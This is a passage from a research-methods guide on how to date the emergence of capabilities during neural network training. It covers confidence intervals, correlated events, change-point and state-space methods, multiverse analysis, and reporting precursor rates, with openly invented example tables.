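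These intervals describe how much a rate could change on new events. They are unsuitable for comparing two rules applied to the same events. Between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, seven of the 31 events in Billa's table gained a precursor and none lost one. Since no event could have lost one, the p = 0.016 that a sign test would give for this difference is meaningless. The comparison should list the events that switched.

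The larger difficulty is that the events are not independent. Billa trained each model on all eight tasks at once, so one disruption in a training run can shift 24 emergence dates together. If groups of m observations have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Billa estimates that the 144 combinations provide about 48 independent observations, one for each pairing of a task with a model size. This amounts to treating the three difficulty levels as perfectly correlated (m = 3, ρ = 1) and the six model sizes as independent. If all 18 combinations for a task had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the effective number would be about 24.

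How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Billa found the collapse before emergence in 54 of 54 cases, from three hard tasks, six sizes and three seeds. The exact 95% lower limit on the precursor rate is:

| What counts as one observation | Number | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task, size and seed | 54 | 93% |
| Training run | 18 | 81% |
| Task | 3 | 29% |

Readers who expect to train the same models on the same tasks again can use one of the first two rows, but any conclusion about hard tasks in general would rest on a sample of three tasks.

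Resampling handles these groups without a formula, unless the rate is 0% or 100%, when every resample gives the same rate. The researcher draws eight tasks at random from the eight, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then draws the seeds in the same way, keeps every difficulty level that belongs to each draw, and recalculates the whole grid. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each cell form its interval. Using the same draws for every rule also gives an interval for the difference between any two cells. The method is crude with only three tasks or three seeds.

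### 7. Repeat the dating without a fixed threshold

Several methods avoid choosing θ, though all of them require other choices. The simplest is to plot each model's accuracy when the internal change happened (21% in the invented run). If accuracy rises steadily, this plot gives the precursor rate for every threshold.

A fitted learning curve uses all the checkpoints instead of the few around a crossing:

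a(t) = g + (c − g) / (1 + exp(−(t − t0)/s)),

where g is the guessing level and c is the level at which accuracy stops rising. The fit yields the middle of the rise, t0, and its slowness, s, with a margin of error for each. The middle is a kind of threshold too, so the researcher should report the range from t0 − 2s to t0 + 2s, which contains the rise from 12% to 88% of the gap between g and c. An internal change before the start of that range precedes nearly all of the learning. The curve fits badly if a model learns in several jumps, and c is uncertain if the run ends while accuracy is still climbing.

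**Change-point detection** methods look for the step at which a series of measurements starts to behave differently. The simplest version splits the series in two and chooses the split with the smallest squared error around the two averages. On the invented run, the best split falls between steps 5,000 and 6,000, with an error of 0.205. Moving it one checkpoint earlier gives 0.216, which is hardly worse, so this method doesn't date the change precisely either. It also assumes two flat levels, but accuracy in this run climbs throughout.

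Another common method, CUSUM, adds up how far each measurement exceeds the level expected without a change:

C(i) = max(0, C(i − 1) + a(i) − m − k).

It signals a change when C passes a limit h. Here m is the expected level and k is an allowance for noise. The settings k and h work much like θ and w, since k and θ determine how large an excess must be, and h and w determine how long it must last.

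*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM and the ruptures software package to estimate when a language model began to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammatical rule. Its checkpoints were at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. Treating such checkpoints as evenly spaced can make steady improvement look like a jump where the gaps widen, so researchers should either interpolate or use a method that accounts for the actual steps.

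Evidence from other settings suggests modest expectations. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard methods for detecting when image models' representations begin to get worse, with alarm limits set on separate control runs. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) found that binary segmentation, which repeats the two-way split within each part, works well without tuning, while tuning other methods to the data can improve accuracy substantially. It also notes that cleaning the data first can filter out real changes. Because tuning is another chance to pick a favourable result, the settings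 belong in the plan from step 1.

**State-space learning curves.** Neuroscientists have long needed to date the moment at which an animal learns a task, from a string of right and wrong responses. Smith, Frank and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Analysis of Learning in Behavioral Experiments*, treat the animal's skill x as a hidden quantity that drifts from trial to trial:

x(k) = x(k − 1) + random change, with P(correct on trial k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ + x(k)))).

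The responses then determine the most likely path of x and a confidence band around it. The software MIT distributes dates learning to the first trial at which there is 95% certainty that the animal performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* explains that the estimate for each trial uses the outcomes of all the others, including later ones. The method is therefore suitable for studying finished runs but not for raising alarms during a run.

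Adapting this to checkpoints means replacing the single response with the number of correct answers out of n, and making the variance of the random change proportional to the number of training steps since the last checkpoint, which accounts for uneven spacing. The confidence band then serves most of the window's purpose, because one lucky test barely moves it.

The rule still leaves open how long the lower limit of the band must stay above chance. MIT's definition requires this for the rest of the experiment, while *The contributions of entorhinal cortex and hippocampus to error driven learning* requires it for only the next three trials. The score that counts as better than chance also depends on the size of the test. With a guessing level of 25% and no information from neighbouring checkpoints, a model must score about 28% on 1,000 questions to be above chance with 95% confidence, but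 about 42% on 26 questions. The same model would therefore appear to learn later on the smaller test. Comparing the band with a fixed θ slightly above chance reduces this effect.

The approach is also useful for studying precursors. *State-Space Algorithms for Estimating Spike Rate Functions* examines when neural activity changes relative to behavioural learning, and analyses both in the same statistical framework, so each has its own confidence band. Most emergence studies treat the internal change as known exactly, although it is an estimate. Billa's RankMe values, for example, come from 200 examples per task. *Analysis and design of behavioral experiments to characterize population learning* (Smith, Stefani and colleagues, 2005) extended the method to groups, estimating each individual's curve together with the population's. An emergence study could do the same by treating runs of one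 model with different seeds as the individuals.

A single date may also be the wrong description if a network learns a task in stages, because each stage then needs its own date. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* fitted a more flexible model to data from over 100 mice and found that most went through three stages of understanding.

**Distances between outputs.** *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't score answers, so it can find changes that no one thought to test for. For each point between two checkpoints, the method samples text from two groups, the L checkpoints before the point and the L after it, and calculates how well an ideal judge could tell which group each text came from. The result is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if the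 judge is always right, and peaks in this value mark transitions.

It still has a window length, L. With L = 1 and checkpoints every 1,000 steps, short prompts to a Pythia model produced peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed sharply at one checkpoint and then went back to roughly what it had been. Setting L = 6 averages out such outliers.

The distance also measures any change in output, whether or not the model has learned anything. Take a parity question whose answer is ODD. If a model goes from guessing evenly between ODD and EVEN to always answering ODD, the distance is 0.33. If a model that knows nothing switches from always answering EVEN to always answering ODD, the distance is 1. Output distances are therefore useful for finding dates when a capability may have arrived, but they are poor confirmation that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside*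 notes that smooth overall training loss can, conversely, conceal abrupt changes in individual capabilities, so only a large transition leaves a visible bump.

Researchers can use simulated data to check how reliable their chosen method is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used artificial benchmark scores to test a method for detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress. In one simulation, the method detected a doubling of the pace about three months after it happened. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. False-positive rates were relatively high on data without any acceleration. A similar test for emergence would add noise to curves with a known t0 and s, and would include flat curves, on which any detection is an error.

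### 8. Keep different questions in separate grids

Psychologists have developed two methods for reporting results under many defensible analyses. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, propose running the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and showing all the results. They applied this to a study of whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle, and found that the conclusions depended heavily on arbitrary choices in preparing the data.

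In *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) select combinations of analysis choices that are justified, valid and not redundant. They plot the estimates from smallest to largest and mark the choices behind each one underneath. They then test whether the curve as a whole is further from zero than it would be if there were no effect. Of the three published findings they examined, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

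Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that many multiverse analyses mix choices that are not equivalent. Some alternatives are interchangeable, but others measure something different or are worse, and including them can hide a real effect or make a weak one look general. Because the number of combinations multiplies with each added choice, a few poor options can end up in most of them.

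Their objection applies especially to θ and w. Onset and mastery are different questions, so f = 0.1 and f = 0.5 need separate grids and separate conclusions. The rules are also ordered from loose to strict, which makes any average over them easy to manipulate. The median of the seven combined precursor rates in Billa's table is 58%. Adding the four missing rules at the strict end would raise it to at least 71% without any new data, if those rules lost no events. For the same reason, "the result held in 90% of specifications" is uninformative about precursors. A specification curve still shows the grid well if it runs from loose to strict and the text focuses on the loose end.

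The joint test can be adapted by shuffling seeds within each model size. The researcher pairs the internal changes from one training run with the emergence dates from another, then recalculates the results under every rule. If the changes and emergence are linked, their dates should correlate more strongly in the true pairs than in the shuffled ones. Three seeds can be arranged in six ways, so Billa's six sizes allow 6^6 = 46,656 combined arrangements. The test has to use the correlation rather than the precursor rate, because shuffling hardly changes the precursor rate when an early change comes before every emergence date.

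### 9. Report counts and release the curves

The main table should give both the count and the percentage for every rule in the grid, because a percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table below uses invented data from ten seeds of a small transformer, each trained on six tasks, for 60 combinations of seed and task. Training ran for 20,000 steps, with a test every 100 steps. "Lost" means lost relative to the loosest rule, and the "clock" is a fixed step, 2,400, taken from the median date of the internal change in separate pilot runs.

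| f | Window (steps) | Events | Lost | Precursors, all events | Precursors, same 50 events | Median lead, same 50 | Clock first, same 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 58 | 0 | 39/58 (67%) | 31 (62%) | 300 | 29 (58%) |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 57 | 1 | 39/57 (68%) | 32 (64%) | 400 | 30 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 500 (primary) | 56 | 2 | 47/56 (84%) | 41 (82%) | 900 | 38 (76%) |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 54 | 4 | 46/54 (85%) | 42 (84%) | 1,000 | 39 (78%) |
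| 0.8 | 500 | 53 | 5 | 48/53 (91%) | 45 (90%) | 1,600 | 44 (88%) |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 50 | 8 | 46/50 (92%) | 46 (92%) | 1,700 | 45 (90%) |

The median lead includes cases where the change came after the event, counted as negative leads. Leaving them out would make the lead look longer and hide part of the rule's effect. Wang and colleagues calculate lead times only for alarms that came before grokking, which is legitimate as long as the misses are reported alongside them.

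The accuracy curves should accompany the table so that readers can apply rules the researcher did not think of. Billa's six models have 1,247 checkpoints in total, so 24 accuracies per checkpoint come to about 30,000 numbers, well under a megabyte. The same file should contain the internal measure at every checkpoint, and the number of test questions and the guessing level for each task. Howe also generates every number in the paper from the saved results by script, which prevents copying errors and makes it easy to rerun the analysis with another rule.

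A results paragraph to go with the invented table might read:

> We fixed the primary rule before training. It required accuracy to close half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy and stay there for 500 steps. Under this rule, 56 of 60 combinations produced an event, and the internal change came first in 47 (84%). Among the 50 events that all six rules detected, it came first in 41 (82%; 95% interval 58–97%, from resampling tasks and seeds). Under the loosest rule, the rate fell to 62% because ten events, six in sorting and four in copying, had begun to emerge before the change. We therefore claim that the change is a precursor of mastery, not of onset. Stricter rules necessarily raised the rate, to 92%, so we do not count this as support. The strictest rule missed eight events because five multiplication runs improved too close to the end of training and three addition runs levelled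 off too low. The median lead was 900 steps under the primary rule and between 300 and 1,700 across the grid. A fixed marker at step 2,400 came first in 38 of the same 50 events (76%), so the precursor rate by itself is weak evidence of a link. Within tasks, however, seeds with an earlier change also learned earlier (mean rank correlation 0.61, 95% interval 0.35–0.79). Only two combinations produced no event under any rule, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. We have released the accuracy and the internal measure for every checkpoint, with the script that produced the table.
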